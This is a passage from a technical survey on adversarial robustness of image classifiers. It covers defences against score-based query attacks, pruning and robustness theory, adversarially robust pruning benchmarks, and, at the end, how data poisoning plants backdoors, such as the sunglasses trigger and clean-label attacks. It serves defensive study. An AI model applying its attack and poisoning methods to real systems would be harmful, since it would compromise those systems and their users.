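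Random scaling looks much stronger, but it preserves the ratios between score gaps, which averaging does not exploit. If the top three scores are 6, 4 and 1, the gap between the first and second is 2 and the gap between the first and third is 5. Their ratio stays at 0.4 when every score is multiplied by the random factor m, so an attacker who sees at least three scores can use it to measure progress without any noise. One of AutoAttack's losses already divides by a spread of scores in a similar way. This method would work less well if the service returned rounded probabilities, because a large m turns nearly all of them into zeros and ones.

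Some query defences distort the scores in a fixed way instead. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) returns scores that rise and fall in waves as the attack makes progress, so the attack gets stuck in a false low point. Dashtbani and colleagues got past it by reversing the search direction after ten failed steps in a row, which raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes much the same attack, which lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet network defended by AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%.

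Fu and colleagues replace the waves with many short, broken pieces, so that neither direction is reliable for long. On the same network, their defence kept 76.4% accuracy under ordinary Square Attack with 2,500 queries. Its worst result was 66.3%, under a version that sometimes accepts changes that seem to weaken the attack. But that version is weak even without a defence, leaving the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under ordinary Square Attack. The defence defeats standard attacks, but its result against a good adaptive attack is still unknown.

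In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue for fixed distortions because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias. Their defence uses the network's gradients to choose scores that steer the attacker away from the most damaging direction, which increases prediction time by about 15%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it lowered Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.9% to 33.8%.

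Their two adaptive attacks succeeded 24.0% and 30.1% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack. One averaged the answers to repeated queries, which could not have helped because a fixed defence gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so nine of every ten queries were wasted. The other was the direction-reversing attack that Dashtbani and colleagues had designed for AAA. Neither attack targeted this defence's bias.

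Random scaling, the dashed-line method and gradient confusion all leave the predicted class unchanged for every picture. Any altered picture that fooled the network before still fools it, so the attacker only has to find one without using the scores. Attacks that use only the predicted class can do this, though they typically need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks may need dozens. An attacker can also compute the altered picture on a substitute network and send it to the service once.

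## Does pruning by itself make a network harder to fool?

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a network, while the defence in the last section dropped a new selection of activations for every prediction. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cite earlier work that removed more than 90% of a network's weights without losing accuracy. They argue that moderate pruning also makes a network harder to fool. Later theoretical and experimental results are mixed, partly because they concern different kinds of pruning.

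### How pruning works

A mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as a layer's weights. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights matched with a one and sets the rest to zero. If a neuron has weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, the first and third weights remain and the sparsity is 50%.

This mask follows the most common rule, magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. The choice of weights can greatly affect accuracy. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) deleted weights from a standard image network, ResNet-50, without retraining it. They tested it on PACS, a set of pictures in four styles such as photographs and cartoons, always using a style it had not been trained on. Deleting a random 20% of the weights cut accuracy from 84.4% to 20.0%, but deleting the smallest 20% left it at 84.2%. Deleting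 the smallest 60% left accuracy at 82.3%, and deleting the smallest 80% reduced it to 46.9%. Retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy, so many methods prune a little, retrain and repeat.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. It can reach very high sparsity, but ordinary processors gain little speed from zeros scattered through the weight matrices. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or whole filters in a convolutional network. This makes the network smaller and faster on any hardware, but accuracy usually starts to drop after less pruning.

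### What a linear score predicts

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and each input adds 0.1 on average to the margin in favour of the correct class. The margin averages 100. An attacker who can change every input by 0.05 can lower it by 50. Deleting 900 of the weights reduces the average margin to 10 and the most the attacker can lower it to 5, so the attacker can still remove half of it.

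Pruning makes this classifier worse, because a sum over fewer inputs is less reliable. If each input also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the full classifier is right 99.9% of the time without an attack and 94.3% of the time under attack. The pruned classifier is right 84.1% and 69.1% of the time, respectively. Pruning also reduces the average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, from 3.2 to 1.0.

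Pruning helps only if the deleted weights add more to the network's sensitivity than to its signal. Suppose 100 inputs are as before, while the other 900 carry no signal and have leftover weights of size 0.2. The margin averages 10, but an attacker can shift it by 14 using all 1,000 inputs. Deleting the 900 small weights leaves the average margin at 10 and reduces the possible shift to 5.

In MNIST, pixels near the edge are black in nearly every picture. A pixel that is always black gives its weight no gradient, so in plain training the weight stays at its random starting value. An attacker can exploit that weight by brightening the pixel.

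### The case for a benefit

Guo and colleagues measured robustness in two ways. The first, r∞, is accuracy under FGSM, with ε = 0.1 in their experiments. The second, r₂, is the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool the network, counting zero for images it already misclassifies. They measured r₂ with two multi-step attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that fools the network.

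For a linear classifier that gets a share t of each of two classes right, they proved that

$$r_2=\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2},\qquad r_\infty\le\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified pictures in each class, ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both formulas divide signal by sensitivity, as in the examples above. For a given t, r₂ is greatest when the weights are proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, which is rarely sparse, so pruning a linear classifier is unlikely to help against ℓ2 attacks. When Guo and colleagues deleted the smallest third of the weights from classifiers that separate 1s from 7s, r₂ fell slightly, from 2.010 to 2.001. However, sparser linear classifiers tended to resist FGSM better.

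Guo and colleagues trained deep networks of two small designs on MNIST and two deeper designs on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. On both measures of robustness, the networks improved as they became sparser, up to a point, and then got worse. Penalising activations had a similar effect. In one MNIST network, accuracy under the FGSM attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9% when the penalty had made 76% of the neurons feeding the last layer inactive, but fell to 21.0% when it had made 95% inactive. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 98% throughout.

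To see what extreme pruning does, they also tested two published MNIST networks against their unpruned originals:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Both pruned networks were easier to fool with ℓ2 attacks, and the second was also weaker against FGSM. Robustness can start to fall before clean accuracy does, so good clean accuracy doesn't show that pruning has been harmless.

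The theory for deep networks shows that random masks lower an upper limit on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. But the distance to the nearest error also depends on the size of that gap, which the theory does not cover. Pruning can shrink the gap, as it did in the first linear example.

The ℓ∞ results are also weak evidence because they come from single-step attacks. In Sazdar and colleagues' tests, an unpruned network scored 65.1% under FGSM at 8/255 but 5.7% under ten-step PGD. The ℓ2 results are more convincing, but no pruned network came close to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists PGD at three times the perturbation budget.

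### Why concentrated weights amplify attacks

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing argument about networks trained so that whole neurons can later be removed, or a layer replaced with a simpler one, with little loss of performance. Such training concentrates a layer's weight in a few neurons or directions, which the paper argues an attacker can target.

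A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. This stretches or shrinks the input by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are the layer's singular values. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared weights, whose square root is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F. If the Frobenius norm is 10 and 100 directions share it equally, the layer multiplies a change along any of them by 1. If only four directions share it equally, the factor is 5, so an attack along one of those four reaches the next layer five times as strong.

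The general bound on the largest factor, ‖W‖₂, is

$$\|W\|_2\;\le\;\frac{1-\tau}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F .$$

Here h is the width of the layer and k is the number of dominant directions. The remaining directions account for a share τ of the summed singular values. The spread s measures how much the dominant directions differ in strength, and is zero when they are equally strong. The limit rises when fewer directions dominate or when one of them is much stronger than the others. Keeping ‖W‖_F separate matters because scaling all of a layer's weights changes its sensitivity without making it easier to prune.

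An upper limit cannot show that a network is vulnerable, and this one can be very loose. With h = 100 it gives exactly 1 for the layer with 100 equal directions, but 25 for the layer with four, where the true value is 5. A lower bound in the appendix is more telling:

$$\|W\|_2\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{1-h\tau^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F .$$

For the layer with four directions, it gives exactly 5. Concentration therefore increases the amplification, provided that the total weight stays the same.

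Similarly, an ℓ∞ attack can change a neuron's output, before the activation function, by at most the attack budget times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Structured sparsity can reduce robustness by concentrating a layer's weight in a few neurons, which raises the largest of these sums. Unstructured sparsity can improve robustness by giving each neuron fewer inputs, which lowers the largest sum.

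Barsbey and colleagues calculate a limit for the whole network by multiplying the limits for its layers and correcting for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a two-class task, the loss under attack is then at most the ordinary loss plus the product of the budget, this limit and the size of the final layer's weights. On a small MNIST network with varying degrees of concentration, the bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the measured increase in loss was 0.947.

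Deleting a neuron cannot itself raise a layer's amplification. In this theory, the vulnerability comes from the training that makes neurons easy to delete, and it remains after pruning.

### Tests of the concentration theory

Barsbey and colleagues mostly tested networks before deleting anything, to separate the effect of concentration from that of the cut. In one experiment, they took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. They attacked it with AutoPGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one:

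| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% |

Mild penalties made little difference. Raising the penalty from 0.005 to 0.01 reduced clean accuracy by less than three points but robust accuracy by two fifths, so lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the loss of robustness.

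The same pattern appeared in fully connected networks, three convolutional designs, another transformer and CLIP. On ResNet-18, it held under FGSM, Square Attack and the full AutoAttack. Very mild penalties sometimes raised robustness slightly before stronger ones lowered it. Adversarial training at the usual budgets made the networks more robust, but concentration still reduced robustness by about the same proportion. The weakness carried over to a new task when Barsbey and colleagues froze a network trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer for CIFAR-10.

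One experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly, using universal adversarial examples, in which a single fixed change fools the network on many pictures. If concentrating the weights creates a few directions in which the network is weak for every picture, such changes should become more effective. These changes did become more effective when the researchers concentrated the weights, but not when they scaled up all the weights together, although both made ordinary attacks more effective.

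Barsbey and colleagues then removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one of which they had trained to be easy to prune. That network did not match the other's unpruned accuracy at any level of pruning, with or without an attack. But it held up much better under heavy pruning, so it may be the better choice for someone who needs a very small network. Choosing separately for each layer how many filters to remove, and keeping the strongest filters similar in size, reduced the loss of accuracy.

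A penalty on individual weights offset the harm from neuron-level concentration under ℓ∞ attacks, as the theory predicts. This fits Guo and colleagues' ℓ∞ results. The penalty did not offset the harm from a few dominant directions under ℓ2 attacks, so the theory does not explain Guo and colleagues' ℓ2 gains.

### Recent reports of gains

Sazdar and colleagues published their pruning method in August 2026 to improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture. It keeps a trained network's weights fixed and learns a probability of keeping each one. If the training styles disagree about whether a weight should rise or fall, the method is more likely to delete it. They then attacked the full network and a version with 80% of its weights removed, using PGD. These are the accuracies on the styles seen in training, for PACS and for OfficeHome, which has 65 classes:

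| ℓ∞ budget | PACS, full | PACS, pruned | OfficeHome, full | OfficeHome, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.2% | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 39.2% | 54.6% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 19.1% | 34.5% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

Pruning raised accuracy under attack by 34 points on PACS at a budget of 2/255. Clean accuracy did not fall on PACS, but it fell by nearly four points on OfficeHome. On PACS, the pruned network at each budget from 2/255 upwards does about as well as the full network at half that budget, so pruning only about doubles the change an attacker needs. Both networks fail at 8/255, where the pruned one was slightly worse on unfamiliar PACS styles (4.1% against 4.4%).

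The attack was also weak, with five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others. Sazdar and colleagues report no test with AutoAttack, a black-box attack or an adaptive attack. Learning the mask may also have made the network so confident that attacks using the usual loss became weaker, so a different loss might narrow the gap. Sazdar and colleagues also did not attack networks pruned in other ways, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from sparsity, from their choice of weights or from the extra training of the mask.

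Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, made only the first step of the classifier sparse. They replaced each picture with 100 to 200 weighted sums of its pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds sums that capture as much of the variation between pictures as possible, and sparse PCA keeps only about 5% of the weights in each sum. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA, though the two had nearly the same clean accuracy. Sparse PCA also did better under 40-step PGD, but only slightly better under Square Attack.

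For a linear classifier placed after these sums, the exact ℓ∞ guarantee is the margin divided by the summed sizes of the resulting pixel weights. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity enlarges the guarantee only if the margin does not shrink too much, the same condition as in the linear example. Their general argument does not apply to ℓ2 changes, because both versions give each sum's weights a length of 1, and the perpendicular sums of ordinary PCA already have the smallest ℓ2 amplification possible under that rule. Consistent with this, the two versions performed similarly under small ℓ2 changes on MNIST. The study compares two kinds of PCA, so it doesn't show how either would compare with adversarial training.

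In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer networks at 99% sparsity. After every pass through the data, they changed which connections existed. They report, more cautiously, that robustness survives on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not that it improves.

### A guarantee in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. An attacker can alter what the policy observes, such as a robot's sensor readings. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, proved that the reward lost to the worst such attack is at most

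$$C\,\varepsilon\prod_{\ell}\min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\,\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\},$$

where the product runs over the layers. For a grid of weights, ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖_∞ are the largest column sum and row sum of the weights' sizes. C collects constants such as the maximum reward and the randomness of the actions. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these measures, so pruning single weights cannot loosen the guarantee.

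The title goes further than the theorem, because the actual loss can rise while the limit falls. For example, a layer with weights 1 and 1 in its first row and 1 and −1 in its second amplifies a change in its input by a factor of at most 1.41. Deleting the −1 raises this maximum to 1.62, because that weight had been cancelling part of the others' effect. But the measure in the formula falls from 2 to 1.73. Pedley and colleagues themselves note that a sharper bound, based on the policy's sensitivity at a particular observation, need not fall with pruning.

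The theorem also assumes that the surviving weights stay fixed, although training after pruning can enlarge them. It applies to policies that choose from a list of actions, or that draw actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. It limits only the difference between rewards with and without an attack, which can be small even when the policy is useless. For example, if a policy had no weights left, its actions would not depend on its observations, so an attack would not change its reward.

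Pedley and colleagues also pruned small policies for three simulated robots during training, using four pruning methods. At the best sparsity for each combination of robot and method, the average reward under attack was 13% to 37% higher than without pruning in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 10% lower in the other. They chose the best sparsity from the same results, which inflates these figures. Random pruning raised the reward by 33% to 37%, more than the 23% to 26% from magnitude pruning, so careful selection of weights does not explain the benefit. The gains were unreliable across the five training runs. Even at sparsities chosen separately for each attack, the worst run fell below the unpruned baseline in seven of the 12 combinations, and in one it earned 22% of the baseline's reward.

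## How much robustness survives when an adversarially trained network is pruned?

Pruning alone gives little protection, so people who need a small, robust network usually combine it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best methods remove 90% of a network's weights and lose at most about four percentage points of robust accuracy. They lose more on ImageNet.

Adversarial pruning chooses which weights to remove by their effect on robust accuracy. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the goal as

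$$\min_{\|m\|_0\le k}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i).$$

Here m is the mask, θ ⊙ m is the set of masked weights, and k is the number of weights to keep. The inner maximum is the same attack as in adversarial training. Nobody can try every mask, because there are over 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100, and real networks have millions of weights.

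### HYDRA

Removing the smallest weights is a quick way to choose a mask, but it ignores what each weight does under attack. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead give each weight an importance score and learn the scores by gradient descent:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give each weight w the starting score √(6/f) · w / max|w|, where f is the number of inputs to each neuron or filter and the maximum is over the layer.
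3. Hold the weights fixed. For each batch, attack the network that uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, ignoring the scores' signs.
4. Adjust all the scores to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, including the scores of weights currently left out.
5. After 20 epochs, delete the lowest-scoring weights.
6. Fine-tune the network, which means training the surviving weights further, again on attacked pictures.

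The mask is either zero or one, so its true gradient is useless for step 4. HYDRA instead computes the gradient as if the mask changed smoothly with the score. Attackers use a similar approximation when a defence includes a rounding step.

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and pruning keeps two of them. The scores start in proportion to the weights, so the first mask keeps 0.8 and 0.5, as magnitude pruning would. If the network resists attacks better with 0.4 than with 0.5, training changes their scores until 0.4 replaces 0.5 in the mask.

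Sehwag and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10. The full network had 51.9% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. The pruned networks had these robust accuracies:

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | about 45% | about 42% | about 37% |
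| Compact network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

Learned scores add less than two points at 90% sparsity but nearly eight at 99%. They also depend on good starting values. With random ones, HYDRA did worse than removing the smallest weights, except at 99% sparsity.

The method also works with randomized smoothing. For a wider network, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 fell from 63.3% to 63.0% at 90% sparsity, and to 56.0% at 99%. These figures are guarantees, so a weak attack cannot have inflated them.

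Choosing which weights to keep while the network is under attack can even create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained network with 0% robust accuracy and used the scores to select half of its weights. The pruned network reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD, without any change to the values of the remaining weights.

### A separate sparsity for each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, which can cripple a small layer. The first layer of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights, so removing 99.9% of them leaves about two. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, therefore learn how much to remove from each layer as well as which weights to remove. Their method, HARP, adds a penalty to the loss on attacked pictures:

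$$\gamma\,\max\Big\{\frac{n}{n_{\text{target}}}-1,\;0\Big\},$$

where n is the number of weights the network currently keeps. If the target is 100,000 and the network keeps 300,000, the fraction minus one is 2. Once the network reaches the target, the penalty is zero, so nothing pushes it to shrink further.

HARP gives each layer a number that sets its share of surviving weights, and learns these numbers together with the importance scores. It starts with a small γ, so robustness dominates at first, and raises γ in steps until the network is small enough. Every layer must keep at least a tenth of the overall target share, so no layer disappears. The resulting networks keep a larger share of weights in their first and last layers than in the middle ones.

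To separate the effects of the method's two parts, Zhao and Wressnegger learned each one alone on VGG-16. At 99% sparsity, learning only the layers' shares gave 46.74% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, learning only the scores gave 39.80%, and learning both gave 48.71%. At 99.9% sparsity, the scores mattered more than the shares. Learning only the scores gave 34.03%, learning only the shares gave 28.02%, and learning both gave 37.36%.

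At that extreme, HARP is much more robust than HYDRA. On ResNet-18, another convolutional network, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.32%, compared with 23.97% for HYDRA and 45.30% for the full network. But clean accuracy fell from 82.89% to 63.80%.

### Training a sparse network from the start

HYDRA and HARP train the full network first, which makes training longer. In Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison, both took 220 epochs, 100 of them for the full network. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the network sparse during adversarial training. They hoped to save computation and reduce robust overfitting, since a network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise its training images.

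Their first method, Robust Bird, searches for a pruning mask during a few epochs of ordinary training, without any attacks. After each epoch, it records which weights magnitude pruning would remove. When this list stops changing much, it fixes the mask, resets the surviving weights to their initial values and trains them adversarially. On CIFAR-100, masks from ordinary training even led to slightly higher robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training.

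Flying Bird starts from a random mask and revises it every 2,000 batches during adversarial training. Each time, it removes the smallest weights and restores an equal number of missing ones, choosing those with the largest gradients and starting them at zero. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It removes more weights when the gap between training and validation accuracy under attack widens, and restores more when the validation loss stops improving.

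The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The sparse networks start at 90% sparsity. The last column gives the calculated number of arithmetic operations in training, relative to training the full network.

| Network | Best epoch | Final epoch | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.10% | 43.61% | 100% |
| Robust Bird | 49.09% | 46.56% | 17% |
| Flying Bird | 50.97% | 48.10% | 18% |
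| Flying Bird+ | 50.88% | 49.27% | 9% |
| Smaller network without zeros, same number of weights | 46.81% | 45.48% | 3% |

Sparsity greatly reduces robust overfitting, but early stopping already avoids most of it. At their best epochs, the sparse networks are no more robust than the full one. Results were similar under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity, where Flying Bird scored 47.55% and the full network 47.41% at the best epoch, and 43.57% and 41.59% at the end. The main benefit of sparsity is therefore the possible reduction in computation. The smaller network in the last row overfits even less but never reaches the same robustness, so where the connections are evidently matters as well as how many there are.

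### Retesting the methods

Comparing methods across papers is difficult because the networks, sparsities and attacks differ. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 adversarial pruning methods and found that only nine had faced AutoAttack in their original papers. They obtained 11 implementations and used them to make 168 pruned models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Some methods failed to train properly on SVHN, so the CIFAR-10 results are more reliable. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

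| Method | Full network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| Flying Bird | None | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| Robust Bird | None | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% |
| Smallest weights, sparsity set for each layer | Not given | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| Smallest weights, equal sparsity in every layer | Not given | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |

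Pruning with HARP lowers robust accuracy by about four points at 90% sparsity and no further at 99%. Retraining is a more likely cause of the loss than the missing weights, since clean accuracy rose from 81.30% to 83.38% as robust accuracy fell. If the missing weights had caused the loss, the network at 99% sparsity should have done worse.

Zhao and Wressnegger's results also suggest that the loss depends on the starting network. They pruned three versions of ResNet-18 to 99% sparsity, each with a different kind of adversarial training. The full networks had robust accuracies of 45.30%, 46.39% and 49.48%, but the pruned ones all ended between 44.89% and 45.58%, so the most robust network lost about four percentage points while the least robust lost none. VGG-16 showed the same pattern.

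The ranking also depends on the attacker's budget. Piras and colleagues found that, of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, Flying Bird at around 8/255 and HYDRA at larger budgets.

Many original papers reported higher robustness than the retests did. The largest gap was 6.37 points, for a method called TwinRep. Its paper reported 49.30% under PGD, while the retest reported 42.93% under AutoAttack. The retests used newly pruned models, so differences in training may explain part of these gaps.

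Simple methods did surprisingly well. The method in the table's second-to-last row removes the smallest weights and sets each layer's sparsity with LAMP, a rule that calculates it from the trained weights with almost no computation. At 99% sparsity, it beat five of the ten more elaborate methods on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Piras and colleagues note that researchers who propose complicated methods rarely compare them with a simple one.

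### ImageNet

Pruning costs more on ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned ResNet-50 and measured clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.25% | 28.79% |
| HARP, 90% sparsity | 55.21% | 22.57% |
| HYDRA, 90% sparsity | 49.44% | 19.88% |
| HARP, 99% sparsity | 34.62% | 11.24% |
| HYDRA, 99% sparsity | 27.00% | 10.09% |

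HARP keeps nearly four fifths of the robust accuracy at 90% sparsity but only two fifths at 99%. Piras and colleagues got similar results when they retested the methods, with 23.35% and 12.56% for HARP and 21.36% and 10.37% for HYDRA. A network that must distinguish a thousand classes probably has fewer weights it can lose.

LAMP, a simple rule for setting each layer's sparsity, also failed on ImageNet. Adding it to HYDRA had helped on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it lowered robust accuracy from 19.76% to 16.95% at 90% sparsity and from 10.01% to 7.78% at 99%.

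The full network was not very robust even before pruning, because Zhao and Wressnegger used "free" adversarial training to save time. The CIFAR-10 networks in these tests are also far less robust than the best on record, so the results may not carry over to the most robust current models.

### Making the choice of weights more stable

Importance scores have a weakness: a tiny change in two scores can swap one weight for another and abruptly change the network. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores for which such swaps do little harm. Their method solves

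$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\|z_\ell\|\le\gamma\|s_\ell\|}\;\hat L\big(\theta\odot M(s+z,\,k)\big),$$

where s is the list of scores, M turns them into a mask that keeps k weights, and L̂ is the loss on attacked pictures. The change z may alter the scores in each layer ℓ by at most a small fraction γ of their overall length (here γ limits the change, unlike in HARP). This is adversarial training applied to the scores as well as the pictures. At each step, the method finds a small change to the scores that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original scores. Fine-tuning then does the same with the surviving weights.

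Adding S2AP to HARP and HYDRA raised robust accuracy in 23 of 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons, but never by more than 1.31 points. On ImageNet, it raised HYDRA's robust accuracy from 20.13% to 24.23% at 90% sparsity. Results on SVHN ranged from a gain of 11 points to a loss of five.

Fine-tuning seems to erase much of the benefit of a better mask. On VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised the robust accuracy of HARP's network from 24.22% to 36.41% before fine-tuning, but only from 41.38% to 42.04% afterwards. S2AP also requires more computation because each step needs another gradient.

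For ResNet-18, unmodified HARP reached 49.47% at 90% sparsity and 42.24% at 99% in the same study, but 45.40% and 45.50% in the 2024 benchmark. Only the first study shows a drop from 90% to 99% sparsity. The differences between the two studies are larger than the gain from S2AP, so small differences should not be given much weight.

The S2AP paper also reports an early test of adversarial pruning on a vision transformer. With HYDRA, robust accuracy was 26.45% at 20% sparsity and 25.27% at 40%. These sparsity levels are far lower than those used for the convolutional networks.

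### Fewer weights and actual savings

Even at 99% sparsity, scattered zeros save ordinary processors little time. The savings Chen and colleagues report are counts of operations, not measurements of time or energy, and they assume that the hardware can skip the zeros.

Storage is easier to reduce, although a sparse file must also record each surviving weight's position. Sehwag and colleagues found that storing each surviving weight in 8 bits cut the weights' storage by a further factor of four and lowered both clean and robust accuracy by less than half a point, even at 99% sparsity.

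Removing whole filters avoids the hardware problem but usually reduces robustness more than removing single weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters from VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning. In the benchmark, HARP's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity was 41.59% when it removed filters and 45.40% when it removed single weights.

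TwinRep was the exception, with 44.30% for filters and 42.93% for single weights. It writes each weight as the product of two numbers and learns both during adversarial training. This shrinks many weights towards zero before TwinRep removes any. For someone who needs a faster network on ordinary hardware, this may be more useful than HARP's 99% sparsity.

### Faulty hardware

A manufacturing defect or wear can also leave a weight on a chip stuck at zero, which is called a stuck-at-zero fault. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated such faults in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. They removed the smallest weights, retrained the network and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero at random.

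The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than an ordinary network's, and the gap became noticeable once faults affected more than 20% of the weights. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training produces a finely placed decision boundary that faults easily disturb, but they did not test this explanation.

The effect of pruning is less clear. The table gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation where it was large.

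| Sparsity before faults | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty | 80% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% | 60.5% (± 29.5) | 11.3% |
| 40% | 91.3% | 81.1% (± 4.7) | 12.5% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 54.8% (± 17.8) | 11.8% |

Without faults, pruning 80% of the weights lowered performance by less than two points, because the network could adapt during retraining. Random faults, however, affect large weights as well as small ones, and the network is not retrained afterwards. At a 40% fault rate, results varied so much between runs that the apparent advantage of moderate pruning could be due to chance.

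## Can pruning remove a backdoor?

Unlike pruning to save space, pruning to remove a backdoor is meant to erase something the network has learned, namely the link between a trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. This can work if the link sits in neurons that the network uses for nothing else. Simple attacks often put it in such neurons, and pruning them removes the backdoor with little harm to the network's other abilities. More careful attacks put the link in neurons that the network also uses for ordinary inputs, and these backdoors often survive pruning.

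### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reproduced three attacks, the first on a face-recognition network trained on pictures of 1,283 people. They added the same pair of sunglasses to pictures of 180 of these people and labelled all the altered pictures as one target person. Training lowers the loss on these pictures as it does on any others, and the sunglasses are the one thing they share, so the network learns to associate the sunglasses with the target. The trained network still recognised 97.8% of unaltered faces, but it identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as the target.

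The second attack took 3,000 recordings of spoken digits and added 300 with a noise pattern, each labelled as the next digit up. The third put a sticky note on traffic signs and gave them random wrong labels. Some later attacks, called clean-label attacks, leave the labels unchanged. They add the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

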